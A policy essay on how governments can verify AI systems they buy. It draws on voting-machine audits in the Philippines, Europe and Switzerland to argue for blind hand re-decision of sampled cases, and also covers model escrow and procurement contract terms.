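Several governments have bought voting machines from foreign companies and then had to persuade the public that the machines counted correctly. Some had experts read the code, often too late to affect the election. Counting a random sample of paper ballots by hand gave better evidence, and the people who did it didn't have to understand the software. An office that uses an AI model can similarly check a random sample of the model's decisions by hand.

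### The Philippines and the right to read the code

A 2007 law gives Filipinos unusually strong rights to inspect voting software. Once the Commission on Elections (Comelec) has chosen a system, it must "promptly" open the source code to any party or group that wants to review it. GMA News' *Comelec offers to put $10M in escrow to facilitate source code release* lists three further conditions that Comelec must meet three months before an election: a completed review of the code, a copy held by the central bank, and a certificate that the machines use the reviewed code. The certificate requires the same proof of binary equivalence that the inspectors of Huawei's equipment struggled with.

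In 2010 the Philippines used counting machines nationwide for the first time, scanning and counting paper ballots with machines from the company Smartmatic. CenPEG, a civic group, had asked the Commission on Elections (Comelec) for the code in May 2009. According to the Supreme Court of the Philippines' *Center for People Empowerment in Governance vs. Commission on Elections* (2010), Comelec agreed in June to release the counting software but did not, and in August it replied that the code did not exist yet. In February 2010 it deposited the code at the central bank. CenPEG objected that the deposit met a different section of the law and did not let anyone review the code.

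Comelec did offer a review, according to *Philippines* (2013), a case study by the National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American non-profit. Reviewers who signed a non-disclosure agreement could read the code on two computers at Comelec's headquarters, with a Smartmatic technician guiding them. The civic groups refused. The political parties didn't review the code either, and some later admitted that they hadn't understood why it mattered and might have lacked the skills. Only SysTest Labs, a Colorado company that Comelec had hired, reviewed the code. It found the system acceptable but reported a number of deficiencies. A senatorial candidate eventually published its report.

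On 21 September 2010, four months after the election, the Supreme Court ordered Comelec to give the code to CenPEG and other interested groups immediately. But Smartmatic had only licensed the code from another company, Dominion Voting Systems, which cancelled the licence and said Smartmatic owed it $10 million. Smartmatic sued Dominion in Delaware. The certified code for the 2013 election was with the testing laboratory in the United States, and GMA News reported that the laboratory could not release it without Dominion's consent. Comelec offered to set aside the disputed $10 million until the court decided who should have it.

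Rappler reported that Dominion consented on 6 May 2013, a week before the election. Comelec offered the code for review three days later. AES Watch, a watchdog group, said a full review would take six to twelve months. So a clear law and a Supreme Court order had not produced a useful public review in two elections, largely because Comelec had a contract with a company that couldn't disclose the code without Dominion's consent. A ministry that buys an AI service through a local integrator is in much the same position.

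The process ran more smoothly for the 2022 election. Pro V&V, a laboratory in Alabama, reviewed the code, and Comelec received it on USB sticks in sealed envelopes five months before the vote (Galvez, 2021, *Comelec receives 2022 elections source code from US*). Comelec then planned to deposit it at the central bank.

### What happened when Comelec opened the code for 2025

For the 2025 election, Comelec switched to machines from Miru Systems, a South Korean company. The Manila Times (2024) reported that Miru had agreed to let anyone see the code, but *Comelec vows transparency in 2025 elections source code review* (2024) reported that reviewers needed accreditation and the endorsement of two government departments. Comelec gave them two months, starting in October 2024, and a room with 100 computers. In December it extended the review into January because the reviewers did not yet have the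 secured versions intended for the final software, its spokesman told the Daily Tribune (2024).

Comelec does not seem to have published what these reviewers found. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Final Report* says that some people complained to its observers about limited opportunities to study the code in detail. Jimenez's *Source Code Review* describes a weakness in earlier public reviews. They examined code that a laboratory had already certified, so their findings could at most improve the next version.

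Two days before the vote, Harold Respicio, a lawyer running for vice-mayor, pointed out that the published audit report covered version 3.4.0 of the software, while the machines were to use 3.5.0. CoverStory's *Kontra Daya flags the automated election system used on Election Day* reported that the two versions also had different hashes, so the files could not be identical. According to VERA Files' *FACT CHECK* (2025), Comelec explained that version 3.4 had passed the audit and was then renamed 3.5. Pro V&V, which had again reviewed the code, gave Comelec a different account. GMA News reported that the laboratory said it had reviewed version 3.5, but its report was out of date because it left out changes that Miru had submitted on 28 March. The laboratory said a corrected report would differ only in the file name, version number and hash.

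Both accounts could be true if Miru's changes were trivial, but the public had no way to check. Comelec had published only one of the six annexes to the certification report. It had also deposited the source code at the central bank by 24 March, according to the date on a photograph in Manila Bulletin's *Comelec, BSP secure deposit of source codes for May 2025 polls* (2025). Unless Comelec later replaced that deposit, the central bank held older code than the machines were running.

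Respicio had already published a video in January claiming to show that the machines could be hacked. In response, Comelec sought to have him charged with "cyber libel" and said it would try to disqualify him as a candidate. The EU observers called the case particularly concerning. He may have been wrong about the hacking, but a government that wants outsiders to look for faults can't threaten them with prosecution when they report one.

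### Counting the paper

The Philippines also has its voters' original paper ballots. After each election, teams hand-count the ballots from randomly chosen precincts and compare the results with the machines' counts.

| Election | Agreement between hand and machine counts |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 99.60% |
| 2013 | 99.97% |
| 2016 | 99.90% |
| 2019 | 99.995% |
| 2022 | 99.94% |
| 2025 | 99.997%, with 723 of 762 ballot boxes counted |

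The figures up to 2019 come from the national statistics authority, as Cu (2019) reported them, and the last two come from Comelec's chairman, whom GMA News quoted. The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ) gives slightly different figures for some years.

The 2010 audit found about 80 times as many errors as Comelec's contract documents allowed, which was one in 20,000 (99.995% accuracy). NDI adds that the sample left out places that were hard to reach, and that the audit ended more than two months after the election. By 2013 the audit had improved a lot. Nobody outside the official process had time to read the code that year, but the hand count in more than 200 precincts, described in *Manual audit shows PCOS count 99.97% accurate* (Flores, 2013), was fairly good evidence that the machines had counted properly.

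Paper ballots also helped settle a dispute over the 2016 election. Ferdinand Marcos Jr., who had narrowly lost the vice-presidency, alleged fraud. Officials recounted the ballots in three provinces his side chose, and the winner's lead grew, PCIJ reports. The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed his complaint after four years.

In 2025 the machines also printed receipts for voters to check, and some voters said their receipts did not match their votes. Comelec replied that these voters had probably forgotten whom they voted for. There was no procedure for using the receipts to verify the result. A record that people can check is of little use if officials have no plan for handling mismatches.

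### Machines that left nothing to recount

Ireland, the Netherlands and Germany used machines from the Dutch company Nedap. Voters pressed buttons, and the machines stored their votes electronically without a paper ballot.

Ireland tried the machines in 2002 and then bought 7,500 of them for nationwide use in 2004. That spring an independent commission reported that it could not vouch for the system's accuracy or secrecy, partly because the software was still changing and it had not seen all the code. The government put the machines into storage. In 2006 the commission concluded that the machines would be usable after some modifications, but it could not recommend the election management software. The prime minister welcomed this as an "overall validation of the €46 million investment" (Oireachtas, 2006). The computer scientist David Wagner thought the commission had been too lenient and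 called its technical analysis a disappointment in *Irish eVoting Vetoed* (2006).

The government gave up the project in 2009. By 2012 it had spent €54.756 million, according to MerrionStreet's *Minister Hogan plans to sell electronic voting equipment* (2012), a government statement. Nobody offered to buy the machines for elections. The Irish Times' *Controversial €55m e-voting machines to be scrapped* reported that a recycling company paid €70,267 for all the equipment, which is about €9 per voting machine.

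About 90% of voters in the Netherlands used a Nedap machine. Kitcat (2006), in *Netherlands Nedap machines have more cracks than old paint*, reports that the Irish commission's findings gave a head start to a small Dutch campaign group called We Do Not Trust Voting Computers. The group obtained three machines, started work in August 2006 and published numerous flaws six weeks later. All 8,000 Dutch machines used the same physical key. *Studying the Nedap/Groenendaal ES3B voting computer* (Gonggrijp and Hengeveld) describes how the group installed its own software, which anyone with brief access to a machine could do. The Register (2007) reported that many machines also gave off radio signals that outsiders could pick up from 20 to 30 metres away and that could reveal how someone had voted.

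The Dutch ministry had also seen the reports of problems in Ireland and ignored them, according to NDI's *Netherlands* (2013). An official inquiry found that the ministry's staff lacked technical knowledge and had come to depend on the vendors. The machines had passed their tests, but the testers had used outdated standards and kept the reports secret, according to NDI's *Re-evaluation of the Use of Electronic Voting in the Netherlands*. In September 2007 the government announced that it would withdraw the rules for approving the machines, and on 1 October a court cancelled the approval of every Nedap machine in the country (*Netherlands*). The government named the missing paper trail as the biggest shortcoming, and Dutch voters went back to marking ballots with red pencils.

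In March 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election reliably and without specialist knowledge. A political scientist and his son, a physicist, had challenged the result of the 2005 election, in which about two million Germans voted on Nedap machines. Voters could not check the count because the machines kept the only record of their votes, and the court did not accept official tests of sample machines as a substitute. It let the result stand because there was no evidence of errors or tampering. It also allowed for machines that produce a second record, such as paper, that people can check.

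This rule applies to elections, and courts don't hold a pensions office to the same standard. But the office could adopt a modest version of it by listing the facts and the rule behind each decision in the decision letter. An applicant who knows nothing about AI could then see, for example, that the office counted 31 years of contributions when she paid for 34.

### Switzerland published the code early

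Switzerland got much more out of publishing code than the Philippines did. Swiss Post, the state-owned postal company, used an internet voting system from Scytl, a company in Barcelona. In February 2019 it published the source code of a new version, which no canton had used yet, and invited people to attack a test copy. More than 3,000 people registered, and none managed to change votes undetected. But three researchers, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague, found a serious flaw by reading the code.

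The flaw was in the step that protects secrecy. The system shuffles the encrypted votes so that nobody can link a vote to a voter, then produces a mathematical proof that the shuffled votes are the same ones that went in. The proof is sound only if nobody knows a certain relationship between the numbers it uses. Scytl's code did not ensure this, so someone who controlled the shuffling computer could have chosen numbers whose relationship they knew, replaced some votes, and still produced a proof that passed every check.

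Swiss Post said that the error had first come up in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Later in March the same researchers found another flaw, and this one also affected the officially certified version that four cantons were already using. Swiss Post suspended the system before the next vote. The electoral commission of New South Wales in Australia, another Scytl customer, acknowledged that the shuffling flaw also affected its software.

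Switzerland benefited from publishing the code before the new version went into service. Few countries have a cryptographer who could have found this flaw, but once the code was public, cryptographers in any country could examine it. A government could publish its own AI portal's code, prompts and filters in the same way. Publishing a model's weights would help less, because nobody can yet read them as Lewis and her colleagues read Scytl's code.

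### Checking the result instead of the software

In 2006 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and John Wack of NIST proposed that voting systems should have a property they called software independence. A system has it if an undetected change or error in the software cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the election's outcome. The software may still be faulty or even malicious, but people have some other way to find out if it has produced the wrong winner.

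The Nedap machines failed this test because there was no other record to compare the stored votes with. A system that scans paper ballots can pass, but only if someone checks the paper. Rivest and Wack also defined a strong version of the test, in which people must be able to detect an error and correct it without holding the election again.

A risk-limiting audit is an efficient way to check paper ballots. The statistician Philip Stark began developing the method in 2007, and in 2017 Colorado became the first American state to use it in a statewide election. Auditors draw ballots at random and continue until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If they never find it, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit, written α, is the largest chance that the audit will approve a wrong outcome.

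Suppose the risk limit is 5% and the machines report 55% for Ana and 45% for Ben, so the margin m is 0.10. One version of the audit works as follows.

1. The auditors start with a score of 1 and draw ballots one at a time.
2. For each ballot for Ana, they multiply the score by 1 + m, which is 1.1.
3. For each ballot for Ben, they multiply it by 1 − m, which is 0.9.
4. They stop and confirm the result when the score reaches 1/α, which is 20.

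If the election was a tie, a sampled ballot is equally likely to be for Ana or Ben, so the average multiplier is (1.1 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 1. The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, so the audit has at most a 5% chance of confirming Ana's victory. The chance is even lower if Ben won.

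If the machines' count is right, the score tends to grow. Its natural logarithm rises with each ballot by an average of

(1 + m)/2 × ln(1 + m) + (1 − m)/2 × ln(1 − m) ≈ m²/2

and the audit ends when the logarithm reaches ln(1/α). Dividing one by the other gives the approximate number of ballots:

n ≈ 2 ln(1/α) ÷ m² = 2 × 3.0 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 600

This is an average, and about one audit in ten would need more than 1,200 ballots because an unlucky draw can slow the score down. The number of voters doesn't appear in the formula, so 600 ballots are about as informative in a country of 50 million voters as in one of 500,000. The margin matters far more. With a margin of one percentage point, the auditors would need about 60,000 ballots, and a small country might reasonably count every ballot instead.

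The Philippine hand count checks roughly the same number of precincts whether a race is close or not, so its 99.997% result is reassuring in a landslide but may not be enough to confirm who won the last Senate seat.

### Re-deciding live cases by hand

A government office can apply the same idea to decisions it makes with an AI model. Officials take a random sample of real cases the model has already handled, decide them again from the original documents without seeing the model's answers, and count how often the model was wrong.

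Suppose the pensions office now uses a model to propose a decision on each of 5,000 applications a month. Every month the office does the following.

1. After the month's decisions are complete, the office numbers every case in its log. Somebody outside the project, such as the state's audit office, draws the sample. Colorado's officials roll dice in public to start their selection, and a ministry can do the same.
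2. A programmer removes the model's answer from the sampled files, along with any summary or score it wrote.
3. A caseworker decides each case. If the model took an applicant's income from a scanned payslip, the caseworker reads the payslip and not the number in the database.
4. Where the caseworker and the model disagree, a senior official settles the case without knowing which answer came from whom.
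5. The office corrects any wrong decision and pays what it owes.

This check guards against several dangers that tests before purchase can't, though those tests may need a similar number of cases. The model can't behave better for the test, because the cases are chosen after it has answered them. If the vendor has swapped the model or changed a filter, the sample includes the changed system's answers. The office needs nothing from the vendor, as long as it keeps its own files and logs.

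The office also needs a stopping rule. Suppose it can tolerate an error rate of up to 3% and hopes that the true rate is about 1%. As in the election audit, it starts with a score of 1 and stops when the score reaches 20. For each case the model got right, the office multiplies the score by 0.99 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.02, and for each case the model got wrong, by 0.01 ÷ 0.03, or one third. A model whose true error rate is 3% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. The programmer can turn this into a table so that the caseworkers don't have to use the formula.

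| Errors so far | Cases needed to pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 147 |
| 1 | 202 |
| 2 | 257 |
| 3 | 312 |
| 5 | 421 |
| 8 | 586 |

Suppose the caseworkers find one error in the first 147 cases. They continue to case 202 but find another error at case 180, so they extend the check to 257. If they find no more errors, the model passes for that month. The office sets a limit of 600 cases, so a model can no longer pass once the caseworkers have found nine errors.

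If the true error rate is 1%, the audit needs about 325 cases on average. At 20 minutes each, that is 108 hours, or about two thirds of one official's working month. The model would pass within 600 cases roughly nine times out of ten. A model with a true error rate of 2% would fail more often than not, even though the office could tolerate that rate. Only a larger sample would make failing such a model less likely.

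The office must also decide in advance what happens after a failure. The equivalent of a full hand count is for officials to decide every case themselves until someone finds the cause. For 5,000 cases a month, that takes about 1,670 hours, the work of ten full-time caseworkers. An office that has dismissed its caseworkers because the model works well would have nobody to do this, and would soon have nobody qualified to do the monthly audit.

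This is harder for small offices, because the sample they need doesn't shrink with the caseload. An office with 400 applications a month would have to re-decide most of them. It could instead pool three months of cases, but it might then discover a problem later.

### Where re-deciding fails

The method assumes that someone can say what the right decision was. A pension depends mostly on age and contributions, so two careful officials should usually agree. They may not agree on which bid in a tender offers the best quality, or whether a family needs a social worker's visit. If two officials working separately disagree on 20% of such cases, a model whose decisions differ from one official's on 20% may be no worse than a second official. The office can have two officials decide every sampled case and check whether the model's decisions differ from theirs more often than theirs differ from each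 other's. It can also check the parts that have a right answer, such as whether the model missed a document. Neither check would show that the officials' shared view is fair, because if they have always marked down small firms, a model that does the same will score well.

Rare errors are a bigger problem for an office than for an election, because a handful of misread ballots will seldom change the result, while every wrong pension decision affects the person who receives it. If a hidden fault affects one application in 10,000, a sample of 325 has about a 3% chance of including an affected case. The office can improve its chances by re-deciding every case in the categories where it knows the stakes are highest, such as refusals to disabled applicants or tenders above a certain value. A planted preference for one bidder might affect a single contract in a year, and only checking every large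 contract would be sure to include it. For applicants and bidders outside these categories, the main protection is an appeal to a human official.

Some people never appear in the sample. If a chatbot wrongly tells a citizen that she doesn't qualify, she may never apply, and the office will have no application to decide again. It can sample the chatbot's conversations instead, if it keeps them, but it will learn less about her circumstances from them than from an application. Some decisions are also hard to undo. The office can pay a pensioner what it owes her, but if it awards a road contract to the wrong company, that company may have built half the road before the office finds the mistake.

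Reviewers may also defer to the machine. An official who sees a confident answer before opening the file tends to look for reasons to agree with it, especially when many more files are waiting. Hiding the answer prevents this in the audit but not in daily work, where officials usually see the model's proposal and sign it. The office can measure the effect by comparing the two. If officials reject 0.5% of the model's proposals in daily work, but the blind audit finds that 4% are wrong, they are signing most of the mistakes. Albania's plan for Diella depends on a human expert signing off on each of its procurement tasks, and the government could use this comparison to check whether the expert catches the model's mistakes.

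## What would escrow of a model protect against?

A ministry can check decisions by hand to find out whether its model works, but that won't stop the vendor from withdrawing the model. Buyers of ordinary software often use escrow, in which a neutral holder keeps a copy and releases it if agreed conditions are met. No government is publicly known to have obtained escrow of a closed AI model's weights. A small buyer has a more realistic chance of getting escrow for the software and prompts around the model.

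### How software escrow works

Under an escrow agreement, the vendor deposits its source code with an agent, usually a specialist company, and the customer can claim the code if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. Without the agreement, the customer would have only the binary, which it could keep running but not repair.

Pinsent Masons, a British law firm, describes the standard terms of NCC, a large escrow agent. The vendor has 30 days to make the deposit, and the customer usually pays the fees. In the most basic test, NCC lists the files and confirms that they are readable and the disk has no viruses. In the most thorough test, testers build the working program from the deposit. Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* also requires the vendor to deposit a new copy after each release of the product.

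To claim the deposit, the customer tells the agent that one of the agreed conditions has occurred, and the agent asks the vendor whether it agrees. According to Escode's *What you need to know about the software escrow release process*, the agent hands over the material if the vendor agrees or doesn't reply in time, since a vendor that has shut down can't reply. If the vendor objects in writing, the two sides go through a dispute procedure before the agent releases anything.

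The customer then has to get the software running. If it has no programmers, it can hire some, perhaps the vendor's former staff, or share them with other customers in the same position, as EscrowTech's *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* suggests.

Some escrow agents now accept AI systems. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* lists prices from $599 a month for one application, plus $499 to set up the agreement, or about $7,700 in the first year. A plan with test rebuilds starts at $1,019 a month, and handling a release costs $199 an hour.

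### Continuity and evidence

Buyers want escrow for two purposes, which need different deposits. The first is to keep the service running if the vendor fails or leaves. A ministry then needs the current version, everything required to run it, and permission to run it. The second is to provide evidence for an inspection or a dispute. If a pensioner appeals in 2028 against a decision from 2026, an expert needs the version that handled her case, even if the office has since replaced it.

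An escrow agreement written to keep a system running may not give an auditor usable evidence. The agent may delete old versions when new ones arrive, and the usual release conditions, such as bankruptcy, don't let an auditor open the deposit while the vendor is in business. Somebody also has to show that the deposit matches the system in use. In 2025, the Philippine central bank's copy of the voting software may not have matched the version in use. A ministry that wants evidence should ask the agent to keep every version until the time for appeals has passed, and to let an inspector examine the deposit when the ministry asks.

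Because a model's answers vary, an expert would have to run the pensioner's case perhaps 100 times and see how often the model refuses it.

### What a usable deposit contains

| Item | What goes wrong without it | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | There is no model to run | Developer |
| Tokenizer, the program that splits text into numbered pieces | The model receives the wrong numbers and writes nonsense | Developer |
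| Serving code and a description of the model's design | Nobody can turn the weights into a working service | Developer or host |
| Safety filters | Citizens may see answers that the old service blocked | Developer or host |
| System prompt, documents and settings | The model lacks the office's instructions and rules | Integrator |
| Fine-tuning data | Nobody can adapt a replacement model in the same way | Integrator or ministry |
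| Test results, with version and date | Nobody can tell whether the restored service works as well as before | Ministry and developer |
| Licence to run all of it, with contractors' help | The state has the files but no right to use them | The owner of each part |

These parts have to match, because a prompt that the integrator tuned for one version of a model may work badly with the next. The agent should therefore store everything as one dated set. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* warns that an AI deposit can pass a check of its files and still fail in practice, for example because the fine-tuning data depend on something that nobody deposited. The only convincing test is to rebuild the system and run it. The pensions office could then run its secret test cases on the rebuilt system and compare the scores.

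The weights alone would be useless to most small states. Running a large open-weight model could cost a state about $640,000 a year for servers, electricity and engineers, many times the escrow fee. A closed model may be even harder to run, because its developer may have written the serving code for chips it designs itself and doesn't sell. A state that had never run a model of this size would have to learn how during an emergency.

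Deposits also go out of date. Anthropic usually commits to keeping a model available for only about a year after its release, so a four-year contract might need four complete deposits, each with its own test.

### Why vendors refuse

Vendors of the strongest models have good reasons to keep the weights private. Anyone who copies them can run the model, and the vendor can't get a stolen copy back. An escrow agent that held several companies' weights would attract foreign intelligence services. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) raises a similar concern about auditors, who might copy weights during an audit. Some developers have publicly committed to protecting their most capable models from theft, so they could hardly deposit the weights with a company that had weaker security than their own.

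*The classified frontier* (2026) reports that in May 2025 an OpenAI representative took the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, in locked metal briefcases and with armed guards. This shows the kind of precautions that moving a model can involve, although the delivery was not for escrow. It went to the vendor's own government, which wanted to run the model on its own supercomputer.

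Vendors may also refuse escrow to protect trade secrets or because the contract is too small. Pinsent Masons says they are more likely to agree to it for custom software or for substantial fees, and that Microsoft would not agree to it for its off-the-shelf products. A pensions office that spends a few thousand dollars a year on a model has little to offer. Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026) reports that even the US government's draft terms for buying AI let contractors keep ownership of base models and give the government a licence to use the system only during the contract.

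Export law can be another obstacle. According to the Harvard Law Review, a June 2026 US order on two Anthropic models covered "sending or taking" them abroad and releasing them to foreign nationals. Under such an order, an American vendor would need a licence to deposit the weights in another country.

Escrow companies' advertising can make their deposits seem to cover more than they do. Codekeeper lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Gemini among the platforms its deposits cover, but further down the same page it says that customers can't deposit the weights of a model they use through a provider. They can deposit their prompts, settings and data, and any fine-tuned versions that are theirs to deposit. Albania's AKSHI could therefore deposit the examples it used to fine-tune GPT, but probably not the resulting model.

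The closest thing to escrow for governments is Microsoft's April 2025 promise to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use them if a court ever required it to suspend its services. The promise covers Microsoft's own code and doesn't mention the weights of any AI model. *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026) describes the company's new partnerships and contract terms but doesn't mention the Swiss copies. Microsoft may well have made them, but a government that relies on them should ask for proof.

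### What a small buyer can get instead

Escrow works better for the integrator's part of the system. An integrator may be a small local company, which is more likely than Google both to go bankrupt and to accept the ministry's terms. The ministry may not need an escrow agent if it already holds the source code, because it can then give the code to another company without waiting for anyone to release it. In a 2026 tender for a national procurement system, for example, Sri Lanka's Treasury kept the standard World Bank term that requires no escrow, but the tender gives the state ownership of the custom software and access to its source code.

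Where a state agency is the integrator, as in Albania, escrow matters more for preserving evidence than for keeping the system running. Albania's audit office could hold dated copies of Diella's prompts, settings and fine-tuning examples, so that AKSHI couldn't change them unnoticed after a complaint. The audit office would have to keep some of this secret. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that applicants could game an AI scoring system if they knew its marking scheme, and the same applies to bidders in a tender.

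On the day of the acceptance test, the vendor could give the ministry or a notary a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the weights rather than the weights themselves. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash, which removes most of the vendor's objections. An auditor who later gets access to the vendor's files can check the weights there against the hash.

A matching hash doesn't show that the vendor was serving that file during the test. Somebody has to establish this on the day, through hardware attestation or by watching the vendor load the weights. A mismatch is hard to interpret, because converting the file to another format changes the hash. And if the vendor deletes the file, the auditor has nothing to compare, so the vendor must also promise to keep it.

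*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes that a public trust give the hash to the cloud host, which would compare it with the weights the developer loads. The paper concedes that this check fails if the developer runs the model on its own hardware. The check could work for Diella, since Microsoft hosts OpenAI's model, but Microsoft is hardly neutral because it also helped build Diella.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious version. The vendor publishes cryptographic commitments to its weights and training data, with a proof that training on those data produced those weights. It can later prove its answers to an auditor's questions, such as whether the data include a certain text, without revealing the data. But the vendor has to disclose the model's design, which makers of closed models often keep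 secret, and the proofs are still too slow for the largest models.

A vendor can also promise to keep a version available for a fixed term, which gives the ministry time to test a successor. The promise costs the vendor little if the term ends before the model's planned retirement date.

### If the vendor leaves the country

Suppose the pensions office uses a closed American model through a local integrator's software. On 1 March the vendor announces that, for business reasons, it will stop serving the country on 30 April.

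| Step | Weights in escrow | Integrator's code and prompts | Fingerprint | Fixed-term promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor gives notice | Help if the agreement covers withdrawal | Not needed yet | No help | May delay the withdrawal or bring compensation |
| Office claims the deposit | Vendor can dispute the claim | Office may already have a copy | Nothing to claim | Nothing to claim |
| Agent delivers it | Export law may forbid this | No likely obstacle | Nothing to deliver | Nothing to deliver |
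| Office restarts the service | Need large servers and engineers | Work with a replacement model, after changes | No help | No help after the term |
| Citizen disputes an old decision | An expert can rerun the case | Show what instructions the model had | Helps only if the vendor cooperates | No help after the term |

The protection depends largely on the wording of the release conditions. Escode's *Release conditions management* gives insolvency, failure to provide support and the end of a hosted service as examples. A vendor that still serves other countries could argue that it hasn't ended the service, so the agreement should name withdrawal from the country as a condition. Codekeeper also suggests a release when the vendor discontinues the version that the customer uses. The makers of the strongest models are unlikely to accept this condition, because they routinely retire versions and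 would have to release the weights each time.

If the vendor disputes the claim, the argument could easily last beyond 30 April. In these weeks the fixed-term promise is the office's best protection, because a vendor that had promised the model until December would break its contract by leaving in April. But it might not break the contract if its own government had forced it to leave. Sri Lanka's tender, for instance, excuses a supplier that can't get an export permit despite all reasonable efforts. The office may also have no time to prepare. Anthropic abruptly disabled two models worldwide after the June order, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

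To restart the service, the office would do better to connect the integrator's software to another model than to wait for the old one's weights. The state can download an open-weight model now, without the vendor's permission, and keep it on an ordinary disk. It should also rehearse the switch beforehand by adjusting the prompts and running its secret test cases on the replacement. If the state has no servers, it can rent eight chips for about $29,000 a month, again assuming $5 an hour for each.

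In October, a widow appeals against a refusal that the old model proposed in February. With the weights, the prompt and her file, an expert could find out whether the model usually refuses such cases. The fingerprint is of little use because the vendor has left and has no reason to give an auditor access. But the office can correct her case without the model. If it kept her documents, a caseworker can decide the claim again, and if it kept the log, a programmer can search for other applicants whom the model turned down for the same reason.

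## Which contract rights can a small buyer obtain and enforce?

A ministry that checks a closed model depends on things the vendor controls, such as permission to test, copies of logs and warning of changes. It should ask for them before it signs, while the vendor still wants the sale. In 2026 the US government wrote such rights into a standard contract clause. It got most of what it wanted on testing but had to make concessions on liability. A small state can copy the wording, but it will probably get more of these rights from a local integrator than from the model's developer.

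### What the largest buyer got

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for US federal agencies, published the first draft of an AI contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft would have banned foreign AI from the contracts it covered and made contractors answer for the companies whose models they used. Contractors objected, and GSA issued a softer draft in June. Its terms include limits on liability and protection for trade secrets, according to the law firm Crowell's summary, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The data company Palantir still wanted GSA to withdraw the rule altogether, Will reports in *'Hallelujah'* (2026).

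The final clause took effect on 19 October. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, GSA issued it as a "class deviation", which lets officials use it before GSA completes the formal process of making a regulation, which is still to come. The table's last column relies on *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026).

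| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The government may test the live system with its own benchmarks, and the contractor must supply the tools | The same right, but the contractor need only make best efforts to supply the tools |
| Replacement models | Reasonable efforts to give access 30 days (major versions) or 15 days (minor ones) before the old model goes | The same, with weaker duties if another company retires the model |
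| Harmful changes | Notice within seven days of identifying them | The same |
| Records of a system's intermediate steps | The system must summarise them | Only the steps that the system performs and records |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Shutdown costs after a contractor's breach | Reasonable costs, for breaking rules on political neutrality | At most 25% of the affected order |

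The right to test remained even though vendors disliked it. *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026), from a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked for widely available tests instead of undisclosed government ones. The right to suspend use became stronger.

Even the March draft did not require access to a model's weights or training data, and it required only documents the vendor already had. A small state that demands white-box access is therefore asking for more than the US government did in its first draft.

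Most US federal contractors are integrators, and their objections are the most relevant ones for a small buyer. In the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), they argue that they can't make a model's developer disclose more or stop its staff from reading customers' data. The final clause partly accommodates this objection. If another company retires the model, the contractor must pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement. An integrator in Albania has even less influence over OpenAI than one in the United States.

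### Model clauses from Europe and Australia

Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* lists several sets of ready-made clauses, including sets from the EU, the Australian government and the GovAI Coalition, a network of American public bodies.

The EU's clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. They turn the requirements of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, into promises to the buyer about risk management, data, documentation, logs and human oversight. They also provide for audits by the buyer or someone acting for it, but leave price, liability and governing law to the main contract. The Australian clauses cover suppliers that build an AI system for the government and suppliers that use AI to deliver some other service. The second group must disclose that they use AI and keep records.

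The EU's clauses give buyers the strongest audit rights, but they suit a supplier that controls the system it sells. GSA's clause is more useful when someone else hosts and updates the model, because it sets time limits in days. For off-the-shelf products, the Open Contracting Partnership advises buyers to compare the vendor's standard terms with their own needs, and warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail. A small ministry could base its contract with the integrator on the EU's clauses and ask the model's developer to accept only a few of GSA's time limits.

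### The vendor's own terms

If nobody negotiates, the vendor's standard terms apply. These typically let the vendor change the service and don't guarantee correct answers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms have limited most claims to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A pensions office that pays $5,000 a year could recover no more than $5,000, even if the model's mistakes cost pensioners $500,000. American developers usually choose Californian law to govern the contract, or Irish law for customers in the EU.

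Abraham and Bucknall surveyed nine developers and found that the terms of six restrict, or might restrict, benchmarking. Large vendors generally offer their existing certificates and SOC 2 reports instead of an inspection. OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to train on business customers' data unless the customer agrees. But BSA, a software trade group, asked the US General Services Administration to let contractors use the government's inputs and outputs to "develop, improve, operate, and support" their products, so a ministry shouldn't assume that a default promise will last.

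The final GSA clause overrides any conflicting vendor terms, including those that a user accepts by clicking. A ministry's contract needs a similar provision. Otherwise, an official who clicks "I agree" while installing an update may give the vendor grounds to argue that the ministry has waived a right it negotiated.

### Wording an auditor can use

GSA's March draft let the government test the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so a vendor couldn't offer a separate demonstration model for the test. It also let the government test "at any time using its own benchmarks", so the buyer could keep its questions secret. The draft made the answers government property but didn't expressly mention publishing test results. A small buyer should ask for permission to publish them and to share them with other governments, its audit office and parliament. Chile should take particular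 care, since its memorandum with OpenAI reportedly has a confidentiality provision.

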